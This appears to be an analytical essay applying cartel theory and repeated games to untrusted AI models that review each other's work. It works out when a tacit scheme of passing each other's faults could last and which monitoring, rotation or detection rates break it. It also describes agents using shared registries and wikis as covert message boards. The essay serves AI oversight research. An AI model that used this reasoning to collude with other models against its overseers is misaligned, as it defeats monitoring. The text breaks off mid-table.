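# Covert coordination between untrusted AI models that cannot communicate: which schemes could last, and which monitoring breaks them

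## Cartels, untrusted AI models and coordination without messages

Organisations that deploy AI models often have one model check another's work. The check is useful only if the checker reports the faults it finds, but models that check one another might all score better if none of them reported faults. Firms in a market have a similar incentive when they can all earn more by competing less, as they sometimes can. The economic theory of cartels covers how such arrangements start, what keeps members in line and what makes the arrangements collapse. Parts of that theory also apply to AI models, including models that cannot send one another messages.

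### What a cartel has to solve

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to stop competing. Members usually fix or raise prices, restrict supply, or divide the market among themselves, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on competition policy. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined 329 million euros for a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that the two companies had allocated geographic markets, exchanged sensitive commercial information and agreed not to poach each other's staff. The objection to cartels is that competition works only when competitors set their prices independently, as the International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities, puts it.

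A cartel agreement is harder to keep than to make, because every member has a reason to cheat. Once the cartel has raised the price, a firm that secretly sells a little cheaper takes customers from the others and earns more than its share. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, examined about 20 European Commission cartel decisions, nearly all from 2000 to 2004, to see how real cartels dealt with cheating.

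Cartel members first needed a scheme, meaning a pattern of behaviour that benefits the participants jointly at their customers' expense. Vitamin makers needed only a short price list. The makers of carbon and graphite parts for electrical machinery sold so many varieties that their cartel wrote a pricing formula. It began with the volume of carbon in cubic centimetres, added charges for fittings, screws and springs, and then applied one coefficient for the currency and another for the order size. Firms would be very unlikely to arrive at that formula without talking.

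Then the members had to notice and respond to defection, which means breaking the scheme for one's own gain. The graphite electrode cartel charged 10% above the standard price for a 28-inch electrode and 40% above it for a 30-inch one. One member, Showa Denko, introduced a 28.75-inch model at the 28-inch price. The other members saw this as cheating by quality, and the two market leaders told Showa Denko to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the model. Showa Denko stopped selling it. The ability to see such a move is called internal monitoring, and a response that makes the move unprofitable is called enforcement.

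The members had to hide all of this from the authority. External monitoring is the authority's ability to detect a scheme, and the tools the OECD lists for it include statistical screening of prices, whistleblower systems and leniency programmes, which spare or reward the first member to report. Members who monitor one another make detection easier, because the regular meetings and shared sales figures they use are also the evidence an investigator hopes to find.

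### Collusion with and without messages

Collusion is explicit when the participants communicate, whether in secret meetings, in written agreements or by telephone. It is tacit when they reach and maintain a scheme only by watching outcomes, without exchanging messages.

Before 2012, the three French mobile operators, Orange, SFR and Bouygues, all avoided offering cheap plans, which would have drawn customers away from their expensive ones. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Bourreau and others showing that each of the three launched a low-cost brand when a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market. Tacit collusion can thus take the form of not doing something. A group of checkers that fail to report faults would be doing much the same, and an omission needs less coordination than a price formula.

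Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and others in which independent pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they exchanged no messages. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A study summarised in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. That result strongly suggests collusion, though the collusion is inferred from margins.

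Tacit collusion is not illegal in itself under competition law. In Europe, this has been settled doctrine since at least the *Dyestuffs* (1972) and *Wood Pulp II* (1993) cases, as the Chilean competition-law centre CentroCompetencia explains. An authority needs some evidence of an agreement before it can act. Someone who runs AI models does not need such evidence and can retrain or withdraw a model because its results look wrong.

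Harrington argues that messages must matter a good deal to cartels, because members of the cartels he studied met often and regularly even though each meeting risked discovery and a fine. The meetings presumably earned them more than tacit collusion would have. If that holds for AI models, cutting off their communication should make their schemes less effective but not impossible. But Harrington's sample contains only cartels that an authority found and successfully prosecuted, and he warns that these may be the less effective ones. The sample also provides little direct evidence about tacit schemes.

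### Why overseers have models check one another

An overseer is the person or organisation that deploys the models and wants their work checked honestly. Models are faster and cheaper than human checkers and available in any quantity, so overseers increasingly use them instead. Having one frontier AI agent monitor another is now typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors, often built from the developer's own models, have become the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies.

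A model is untrusted when its overseer cannot rule out that it would act against the overseer's aims. The term describes what the overseer knows, so a model that behaves perfectly can still be untrusted. Many models are untrusted by this definition, since UK AISI says developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Monitors can be untrusted too. The proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn for testing developers' safety claims lists the claim that the monitors are trusted separately from the claim that they would detect misbehaviour.

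A second model adds protection only so far as it fails in different places from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put numbers on this. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the other errs too, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. In general the rate of joint error is

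$$J = xy + r\sqrt{x\,y\,(1-x)(1-y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two models' error rates and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of paired open-weight models. Put that into the example and the joint error rate comes to about 2.1%, four times what independence would give.

Using two models from different developers does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,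 Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models like themselves.

Two models with the same blind spot will pass the same faults without any scheme. Offering a reward for finding those faults may do little, since neither model recognises them. Collusion begins when the checker recognises a fault and passes it anyway. In both cases, the overseer sees only that the two models agree.

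Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They point out that many of the more promising ideas for making advanced AI safe set models against each other, and that these ideas fail as soon as the models collude. Some researchers think collusion is easy to prevent, and Hammond and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that developers can restrict the models' communication channels, architectures, training data and objectives. They reply that very few people had checked whether the safety schemes are robust to collusion.

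The Alignment Project, a research programme of the AI Security Institute, has made this one of its open problems. Its agenda page, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, notes that some alignment proposals rely on independent models monitoring one another, and gives two reasons for concern. AI models may be better than people at making credible commitments, for instance by showing one another their code or their reasoning. And the actions on which they coordinate in the absence of communication may differ from those people would pick, which would make the coordination harder to detect. (Two cases from 2026, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* document, are of a different kind, because there the agents turned a shared package registry and a public wiki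 into message boards and so did communicate.)

Another question in the agenda is what precise definition of independence these proposals need. The correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measure is one candidate, but it probably isn't enough. Two models could make unrelated honest mistakes and still coordinate on the few occasions when doing so would benefit them. An overseer who finds that a pair's errors on ordinary work are uncorrelated has learned little about whether the models would coordinate on those occasions.

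### From the market to the oversight setting

The parts of a cartel have rough counterparts among models that check one another.

| In a market | In the oversight setting |
|---|---|
| Firm | Model instance (one running copy of a model) |
| Profit | Whatever reward or goal drives the model |
| Customer | Overseer |
| Keeping the price high | Passing a partner's faulty work |
| Cutting the price | Checking honestly |
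| Competition authority | The overseer again |
| New entrant | A further model that the overseer brings in |

Suppose two instances write code and review each other's. Approval of faulty code is worth $B$ to the instance that wrote it, and the overseer gives a reviewer a reward of $c$ for reporting a real fault, with $B$ larger than $c$. If both instances let faults through, each gets $B$ and the overseer gets bad code. If both report, each gets only $c$. If only one reports, it gets $B + c$ and its partner gets nothing. Each instance does better by reporting, whatever its partner does, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which cartel members also face. In a single round, both instances should check honestly. Over many rounds, a scheme can last if the participants give enough weight to future rewards and can punish defection.

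The example also differs from a market, where a firm that cuts its price gains customers straight away without anyone's help. A model gains from checking honestly only because the overseer has arranged for it to, and if $c$ is zero, the model has no temptation to defect.

### Where the comparison is weak

Nobody knows a model's payoffs. A competition authority can look up a firm's profit and safely assume that the firm wants more. An overseer may know which reward the developer used in training, but the model may have ended up with a different goal, so $B$ and $c$ are guesses. They can also change. UK AISI's agenda notes that, unlike in most economic models, training can alter an AI's utility function in response to what the AI has just done. Competition authorities can't do this to firms. The agenda adds that a model that knows it is being trained may act to avoid the change.

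Firms in a cartel remain rivals who would gladly take each other's customers, but the payoffs of AI models might not conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that AI collusion can also arise between systems whose interests already align, in which case the problem is that the systems are jointly misaligned. If two models both have the goal of getting flawed code into use, neither gains by reporting the other, so remedies that tempt cartel members to cheat would have little effect.

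Models also differ from firms in what they remember. A firm remembers which rival undercut it, but a model instance may start each run with no record of earlier ones, and it cannot punish a defection it has no record of. This is only partly reassuring, because overseers often supply the missing memory themselves when they give models access to logs, shared files or past reviews. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, also stay the same from run to run unless someone retrains it, so an instance may be able to predict what a partner will do without any memory of past runs.

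Agreement is also less suspicious among AI models than among competing firms. When competitors all charge the same high price, an investigator has at least a reason to look, but models that review sound work ought to agree, and overseers want them to cooperate on most tasks. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing coordination in general could make agents too cautious to cooperate when it is useful.

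Unlike firms, models can be copied, and this is the hardest difference to accommodate. Idowu and colleagues worry that copying weakens punishment, since a developer can replace a sanctioned model with a slightly altered version at almost no cost. For an overseer who controls which models run, the more serious difficulty is that the supposed competitors may be copies of one another. A copy can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the others will do, whereas a firm has to guess about its rival. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies of one model can even choose the same focal point, an option that stands out to all of them, without being told which to choose.

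Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory for cooperation that needs no memory, punishment or second round. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a near-duplicate can reason that the duplicate will probably make the same choice, so mutual cooperation is likely if it cooperates and mutual defection is likely if it defects. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Philosophers dispute whether the reasoning is sound, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model acts on it. If one does, a scheme could last even after an overseer has removed everything that holds a cartel together.

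## Working out whether a scheme would hold

A participant in a scheme can earn more this round by defecting, at the risk of earning less in every later round. Economists express this trade-off as an inequality, and the scheme holds only if the expected later loss is at least as large as the immediate gain. When the participants are AI models, most of the numbers in the inequality are guesses, but it still shows an overseer which ones matter and how much each would have to change for the scheme to fail.

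### The stability condition

Suppose the two instances that review each other's code do so over many rounds. While the scheme lasts, each earns $c$ a round. (In the earlier example, $c$ was the overseer's reward for a report; from here on it is this payoff.) An instance that defects reports its partner's fault while the partner still passes the defector's, and earns $d$ that round. After the scheme breaks down, both check honestly and each earns $n$ a round. The interesting case is $d > c > n$.

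The simplest threat that could keep the pair colluding is called grim trigger. Each instance lets faults through until it notices that its partner has defected, and after that it always checks honestly, which is what the overseer wanted from the start. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives two requirements for such a threat. The loss it imposes must be large enough to deter defection, and carrying it out must be in the other participants' own interest. Grim trigger easily meets the second requirement. Honest checking by both instances is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone, so once one instance checks honestly, the other does best to check honestly too.

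The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a participant puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff two rounds away counts $\delta^2$, and so on. Staying in the scheme is therefore worth

$$c + \delta c + \delta^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\delta}$$

Now suppose the instance defects once. It earns $d$ immediately. With chance $q$ its partner notices, and every later round pays $n$. With chance $1-q$ the partner misses it, and every later round pays $c$ as before. The total is

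$$d + q\,\frac{\delta n}{1-\delta} + (1-q)\,\frac{\delta c}{1-\delta}$$

Staying is at least as good as defecting when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Writing the first as $c + \delta c/(1-\delta)$ and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves the stability condition:

$$d - c \;\le\; \frac{q\,\delta\,(c-n)}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the gain from one defection. The right side is the loss per round after breakdown, $c-n$, multiplied by the total weight of future rounds, $\delta/(1-\delta)$, and by the chance that the partner notices. Checking a single defection is enough because an instance whose defection goes unnoticed faces the same choice in the next round. If one defection brings no net gain, a series of them doesn't either.

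Solving for $\delta$ gives the minimum patience that sustains the scheme, $(d-c)/\big((d-c)+q(c-n)\big)$. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the same threshold in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which models two sellers who set prices. The sellers can differ in patience and in what they see, so the condition has to hold for each of them separately. The threshold for one seller depends on how well the *other* can observe what it does. To break the scheme, an overseer therefore needs to make the condition fail for only one participant.

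Suppose approval of faulty code is worth 6 and the reward for reporting a fault is worth 4, so that $c = 6$ and $d = 10$. Suppose also that $\delta = 0.9$ and $n = 2$, where $n$ is low because instances that expect an honest review submit fewer faults, which leaves their reviewers less to report. The gain from defecting is then 4. If the partner always notices, the expected loss is 36, far more than the gain, so the scheme holds. If the partner notices a quarter of the time ($q = 0.25$), the expected loss is 9, and the scheme still holds. Without outside intervention, it fails only when $q$ drops below about 11%.

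### What the overseer adds

Suppose that after each round the overseer has a chance $r$ of discovering the scheme and ending it for good, for instance by separating the pair. A participant then has a scheme to lose in the next round only with chance $1-r$, and $\delta(1-r)$ takes the place of $\delta$ throughout:

$$d - c \;\le\; \frac{q\,\delta(1-r)\,(c-n)}{1-\delta(1-r)}$$

This assumes the overseer treats both instances alike afterwards. If the overseer is more lenient with an instance that had already defected, the scheme is even weaker.

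With the same payoffs and $\delta = 0.9$, the overseer faces these requirements:

| Chance that a partner notices a defection ($q$) | Least patience that sustains the scheme | Chance per round of ending it ($r$) needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | over 44% |
| 50% | 0.67 | over 26% |
| 25% | 0.80 | over 11% |
| 15% | 0.87 | over 3% |
| under 11% | over 0.90 | none |

The overseer's task is easier when the models are bad at monitoring each other. If they see everything their partners do, the overseer has to catch the scheme nearly every other round, and few monitoring arrangements could do that. Catching it in one round out of eight is enough if the models notice only one defection in four. An overseer who can't improve detection may get the same result by letting the models see less of each other's conduct, as long as the overseer can still see the records.

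The calculation depends heavily on the scheme ending for good, because catching a pair achieves little if the same pair can then carry on. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse a related case where an outsider sometimes enters the market for one period, sells at cost and leaves, after which the two incumbents resume their scheme. An overseer could do the equivalent by using a trusted checker in occasional rounds. With the payoffs above, the checker would have to be present in more than 89% of rounds to break the scheme when $q = 1$, and in more than 56% when $q = 0.25$.

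The condition depends on what the participants believe $r$ to be. Models that don't know they are being watched have no reason to abandon the scheme early, so monitoring doesn't deter them. It still cuts the scheme short, after nine rounds on average if the actual $r$ is 11%.

Spacing out the rounds also makes a scheme harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the American government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers, which made each auction worth more and delayed any retaliation. In the example, a pair that meets only every third period can no longer sustain the scheme when $q = 0.25$. When $q = 1$, the scheme fails only once the gap reaches seven periods. These results assume that participants discount future payoffs by elapsed time. Firms do, because money earns interest, but a model may discount by the number of rounds, regardless of the time between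 them.

None of these measures helps if $d$ is no larger than $c$, because the left side of the condition is then zero or negative and the scheme holds whatever the values of $\delta$, $q$ and $r$. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) describes a similar case in markets, based on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond. When customers face a cost of searching for a better offer, every firm may charge the monopoly price even in a single round, with no threat of punishment. An overseer who gives models no reason to report faults has a similar problem, and should fix it before considering how patient the models are.

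### Punishment when nobody defected

The analysis so far assumes that a partner might miss a defection but never infers one that didn't happen. In practice, a reviewer may see only that its code came back with a complaint, which could mean that its partner defected or that some other check found the fault. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) works out what a cartel does under that kind of doubt. George Stigler had already argued that secret price cuts were the greatest obstacle to collusion, and Green and Porter asked whether a cartel could survive them.

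Firms in the model make an identical product and choose how much to produce. No firm sees the others' output, but all see the market price, which depends on total output and on random swings in demand. They restrict output to keep the price up. If the price falls below a set trigger price, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that produces slightly more earns more now but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. The scheme holds when, at the restricted output, the expected loss from producing slightly more cancels the immediate gain, so that no firm wants to produce more.

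As a result, price wars happen even though no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so when the price collapses, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would become safe and the scheme would fail. In Green and Porter's illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

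The same doubt can go into the stability condition. Let $f$ be the chance of a false alarm, meaning that a round in which nobody defected looks like a defection. Defecting now raises the chance of breakdown from $f$ to $q$, instead of from zero to $q$, and the scheme is also worth less because it may collapse by accident:

$$d - c \;\le\; \frac{(q-f)\,\delta\,(c-n)}{1-\delta(1-f)}$$

False alarms damage a scheme most when its internal monitoring is already poor. With the payoffs above and $q = 0.25$, a false alarm rate of just over 7% breaks the scheme even if the overseer does nothing. With $q = 1$, the scheme easily survives a rate of 10%.

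When most punishments are mistakes, participants do better with the shortest punishment that still deters than with a permanent one. If $q = 1$ and $f$ is 10%, two rounds are enough. The pair would let faults through for about ten rounds, check honestly for two and then resume. A short burst of strict reviewing after a bad result is therefore weak evidence that two models have started to work honestly, though an overseer who saw it might conclude that the scheme was over. Green and Porter's main point was similar: price wars can be part of how a working cartel operates, whereas economists used to read them as cartels falling apart.

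To arrive at such an arrangement without messages, models would need to settle on a trigger and a length of punishment, and to switch back at the same time. Green and Porter allow that firms might do this tacitly, but think it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because the arrangement is so complicated. They also describe arrangements that would need no price wars. If firms have divided a market by region, they detect poaching quickly and surely, so nobody poaches. Taking turns to win contracts works similarly. Schemes in which cheating is this easy to detect are more plausible for models that cannot communicate.

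### Many schemes pass the test

The condition applies to one scheme at a time, and many schemes can satisfy it. Two reviewers could let every fault through, only the small ones, or faults in alternate rounds, or one could be lenient three times as often as the other. The same threat of returning to honest checking can support each of these schemes.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. In any round, the other players can hold a given player to some minimum payoff if they set out to hurt it. The theorem is that any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimum can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if the players discount the future little enough. The proof relies on the threat that the others will hold any player that departs from the agreed pattern to its minimum payoff forever.

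Under that version, punishers might not follow through, because holding a player to the minimum can lower their own payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) solves this problem for players who are patient but not infinitely patient. Its punishments last a limited time, and any player who fails to punish is punished next. The result always holds for two players, but with more it needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward players for having punished. James Friedman had earlier proved a simpler result for grim trigger, covering every outcome that all the players prefer to a one-round Nash equilibrium.

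A small change in players' patience can greatly change which equilibria exist. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, defecting every time is the only equilibrium when the players' discount factor is below one half. At exactly one half, there are many others, including permanent cooperation.

The theorem does not determine which of the possible outcomes will occur, and permanent honest checking is always one of them. Ivaldi and colleagues state that economic theory gives little guidance on whether an industry will coordinate on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one. Passing the stability test therefore shows that a scheme is possible, but not how likely it is. Firms that can talk can agree on a scheme, while models without a channel have to arrive at the same one independently, which may be harder when more schemes would hold. If a scheme fails the test, patience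 and threats cannot sustain it, and an overseer who has guessed the payoffs roughly right can rule it out.

### More participants

In the standard market model, every extra firm makes collusion harder. If $N$ firms share the collusive profit equally, each gets $1/N$ of it, while a firm that undercuts the rest takes all of it for one round. Ivaldi and colleagues show that collusion holds only if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could sustain the monopoly price but three could not.

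That reasoning doesn't automatically apply to reviewers. A firm that undercuts four rivals takes the customers of all four, but a reviewer that reports one fault collects one reward however many colleagues it has. Adding participants can also make it more likely that someone in the scheme notices a defection. If each of four partners independently has a 25% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 68%. That would strengthen the scheme if the partner who noticed could make the collusion break down for everyone just by starting to check honestly. Extra reviewers help the overseer most when they all examine the same piece of work, because the scheme then needs every reviewer to stay silent.

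Experiments with language models partly support the market prediction. Keppo and colleagues had groups of two to five agents, all running the same 32-billion-parameter model, set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, ten times for each group size. Two sellers ended 22% above the competitive price, three sellers 36%, four 11% and five 3%, and the groups of five never settled on a common price. The rise from two sellers to three contradicts the prediction. The figure for five is low partly because all the percentages are measured against \$1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the study's demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about \$1.31, so their closing price of \$1.51 was roughly 15% above it. This suggests that five sellers coordinated less well than two but still did not compete fully.

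Evidence from real markets suggests that tacit collusion works mainly in small groups. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined mergers in which the European Commission feared tacit collusion and found that it largely confined this concern to markets with two firms of similar size. This shows where the Commission expected tacit collusion, which may differ from where it occurs. Davies and Olczak (2008) add that laboratory experiments on tacit collusion show the same pattern, while cartels that authorities prosecuted had six members on average, often of very unequal size. Members of prosecuted cartels usually communicated, so the contrast fits the idea that communication allows larger and more uneven groups to collude, though Davies and Olczak caution that the evidence is indirect. Two similar models reviewing each other is a common oversight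 arrangement, and this evidence suggests it is the most exposed to a tacit scheme.

### A known last round

Everything above assumes that the participants never know which round is the last. If they do know, the threat of punishment stops working. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the second-to-last round will affect the last one, and they defect there as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short formal proof for a game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. If the game has a fixed and known end, helping is not optimal in any round.

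An overseer could try to use this induction by announcing when a pair's work together will end, but the pair might still cooperate. People often cooperate in long games with a known end, and Fudenberg and Maskin discuss an explanation from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson. If a player thinks there is even a small chance that its partner will return cooperation when defecting would gain more, the player does better by cooperating for a while to preserve that partner's goodwill. A perfectly calculating player then has reason to imitate such a partner. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a long finite game can support every outcome the endless game allows, depending on what players suspect of one another, even if they think those suspicions are very unlikely to be true. The induction can also fail if a single round has more than one Nash equilibrium, since players can then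 reward earlier cooperation by choosing the better equilibrium near the end.

Language models do not follow the induction reliably either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Affonso had 25 models play games including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and fell to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro thus took only the first step of the induction, which is to defect in the last round, and Claude Opus 4.6 more often than not did not take even that step. Newer models may behave differently, since cooperation changed greatly between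 generations, falling from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested smaller models from a single family in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite future than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But their contributions did not depend on which round they were in, and they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. They seem to have responded to the type of game instead of reasoning backward from its end.

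Backward induction can't start from an end date that the models don't know. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which compared models' cooperation with what backward induction predicts for a known end, even though the players hadn't been told that every game would last 15 rounds. Cooperation at around 90% to the end was therefore consistent with equilibrium play. An overseer who rotates pairs on a secret schedule also gives the models an uncertain future, so the rotation counts as part of $r$. Announcing the end may remove cooperation in the final round or two, but the evidence so far doesn't justify expecting more.

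### What patience means for an AI model

A firm that can borrow and lend at an interest rate $R$ per round has a discount factor of $\delta = 1/(1+R)$. Ivaldi and colleagues show that two firms sharing a market equally can sustain collusion if the interest rate is below 100% per round, so real firms that can see each other's prices are nearly always patient enough. Models have no interest rate, and their patience depends instead on how far into the future their goals reach.

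An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time that training directly pressures a model to care about. Suppose a model cares about nothing beyond that span. If an episode contains a single review, $\delta$ is zero, and the model reports the fault whenever reporting benefits it. If an episode contains fifty reviews with the same partner, the model may weigh all fifty about equally, and a scheme could form within the episode, though the episode's known end may affect whether it lasts. An overseer should therefore find out how many times a pair meets within one episode.

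A model may still care about what happens past the boundary, though, and Carlsmith goes on to ask why it might acquire goals that extend further than training gave it reason to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes itself as speculation, lists several things that training might lead a model to want, and they imply very different degrees of patience. A model that wants each single action reinforced has no reason to care about the next round. A model that wants a high reward on the current episode is patient until the episode ends. A model that wants to be deployed, whatever its reward, may care about a long future, and the threat of being withdrawn would influence it more than any change in its score.

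Resetting models between runs affects a different term in the condition, $q$. A model may still care about later runs, but $q$ is zero for a defection in an earlier run unless logs or shared files preserve a trace. When $q$ is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is also zero, however patient the model is, so a scheme that relies on punishment in later runs fails. Resets don't change the condition within a run.

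A model might also count rewards to later copies as its own. It would then care about rewards for as long as its weights remained in use, so $\delta$ would be close to 1 even if each instance reviewed only once. For such a model, ending a session would not end the scheme, but punishment would still require some record that reaches the later copies.

Researchers have tried to measure patience by asking models to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of this type. By the usual formula, the answers of a Claude model and a Gemini model imply that \$100 a month away is worth about \$95 today, compared with about \$72 for the human comparison group. These answers probably do not measure the $\delta$ of the stability condition. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026)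 found that most models' choices over time did not fit any consistent pattern of discounting. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had no time preference of its own and had estimated how people usually answer. Patience also depends on the instructions, since Keppo and colleagues could raise or lower prices by telling agents what horizon to optimise over.

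An overseer who cannot measure $\delta$ can assume the worst and set it to 1. The condition then gives the following requirement for breaking the scheme:

$$r \;>\; \frac{q(c-n)}{(d-c)+q(c-n)}$$

In the worked example this comes to 50% when partners see every defection and 20% when they see one in four, compared with 44% and 11% at $\delta = 0.9$. So the target is achievable even with perfectly patient models if they see few of each other's defections. If the models care about later copies, however, $r$ has to be the chance of ending the scheme for those copies too. If the overseer closes one session and opens another with the same two models and the same shared records, $r$ is close to zero.

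## What real cartels could check, and why many divided territories

The chance that a partner notices a defection, $q$ in the stability condition, depends on what the participants have agreed to do. A firm that has agreed to charge 100 can secretly charge one customer 95, and its partners may never find out. They would notice its first delivery to France if it had agreed to stay out of that market. Real cartels have used both kinds of agreement, and their records give some idea of how well members could check each other and whether easier checking made a cartel last longer.

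### Why secret discounts are hard to see

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms in a concentrated industry want to collude and asked what stops them. He answered that secret price cuts are hard to detect. He thought detection was most of what enforcement required, since rivals will match a price cut once they know of it and the advantage disappears. If members detect cuts slowly or only occasionally, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where cheating gains little, or confine itself to the part of the market it can police.

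Some cartels inspected their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance and that the best evidence of a price came from the buyer. But buyers are unreliable. Buyers who lose a discount whenever they mention it learn to keep quiet, and some buyers invent offers to see whether another seller will match them. A seller can also disguise a discount as other favorable terms, or blame it on a disobedient salesman.

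Suppose each secret discount has a chance $p$ of reaching a rival. If a firm gives discounts to $n$ customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is only 1%, the chance of being discovered is 63% for discounts to 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000, while a discount to one large customer has a 99% chance of staying secret. Stigler therefore expected cartels to maintain their price with small buyers but not with large ones. He expected them to do best when selling to governments, which open sealed bids in public, so every bidder sees what the others bid.

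The evidence on how large buyers affect cartels is mixed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, cites only one explicit statistical test of their effect. Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels dissolved sooner when they sold to relatively large buyers, although he had to measure the size of importing countries instead of individual customers. But the citric acid cartel of the 1990s sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and the vitamin cartels sold to Kellogg, and these buyers seem to have made little effort to break the cartels up. Some cartels gave discounts only to large customers, which may have left those customers with less reason to complain.

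If nobody reveals the prices, a firm has to work out from its own lost sales whether a rival is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player should lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. A fair die would give a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. For 40 losses out of 100, the probability falls to about 2%, and 400 losses out of 1,000 can hardly be bad luck. The loss rate is the same in each case, but chance becomes a less likely explanation as the number of rounds grows. A reviewer that sees only how often its own code draws a complaint has the same difficulty, and fifty reviews may not be enough to tell cheating from chance.

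Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before the others had grounds for suspicion. In one example, there are ten sellers and 100 equally large buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. A firm becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many customers and one rival picks up unusually many of them, a combination that arises by chance about 10% of the time. Without arousing suspicion, the cheat can take extra business worth 5.4% of its normal sales from each rival, or about 50% in total. If the nine others pool their records, the cheat can still gain about 29%. In practice, one of the firms contributing records may also be the cheat.

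Cheating is harder to detect among new customers because no seller had a prior claim on them. In the same market, if one new buyer appears each round for every ten existing ones, a cheat can gain 17% in sales from the newcomers alone without arousing suspicion, even when its rivals pool what they know. With one newcomer per hundred existing buyers, it can gain about 6%.

Stigler admitted that he had little evidence for all this. In 1939, American steel buyers paid on average between 0.9% and 8.8% less than the list price, depending on the product, and the discounts were largest where prices varied most from sale to sale. He took the variation as a sign of poor information, which would make cheating easier. But discounts that differ between customers also make prices vary, so the correlation could have arisen even if information played no part.

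### What each scheme requires members to see

A cartel can fix a common price, limit each member's output, fix each member's share of total sales, assign customers to particular sellers, or give each member a territory. The last two are forms of market division. All five can raise prices, but they differ in what members need to observe.

| Scheme | What a member must observe | When defection shows | Whether it identifies the defector |
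|---|---|---|---|
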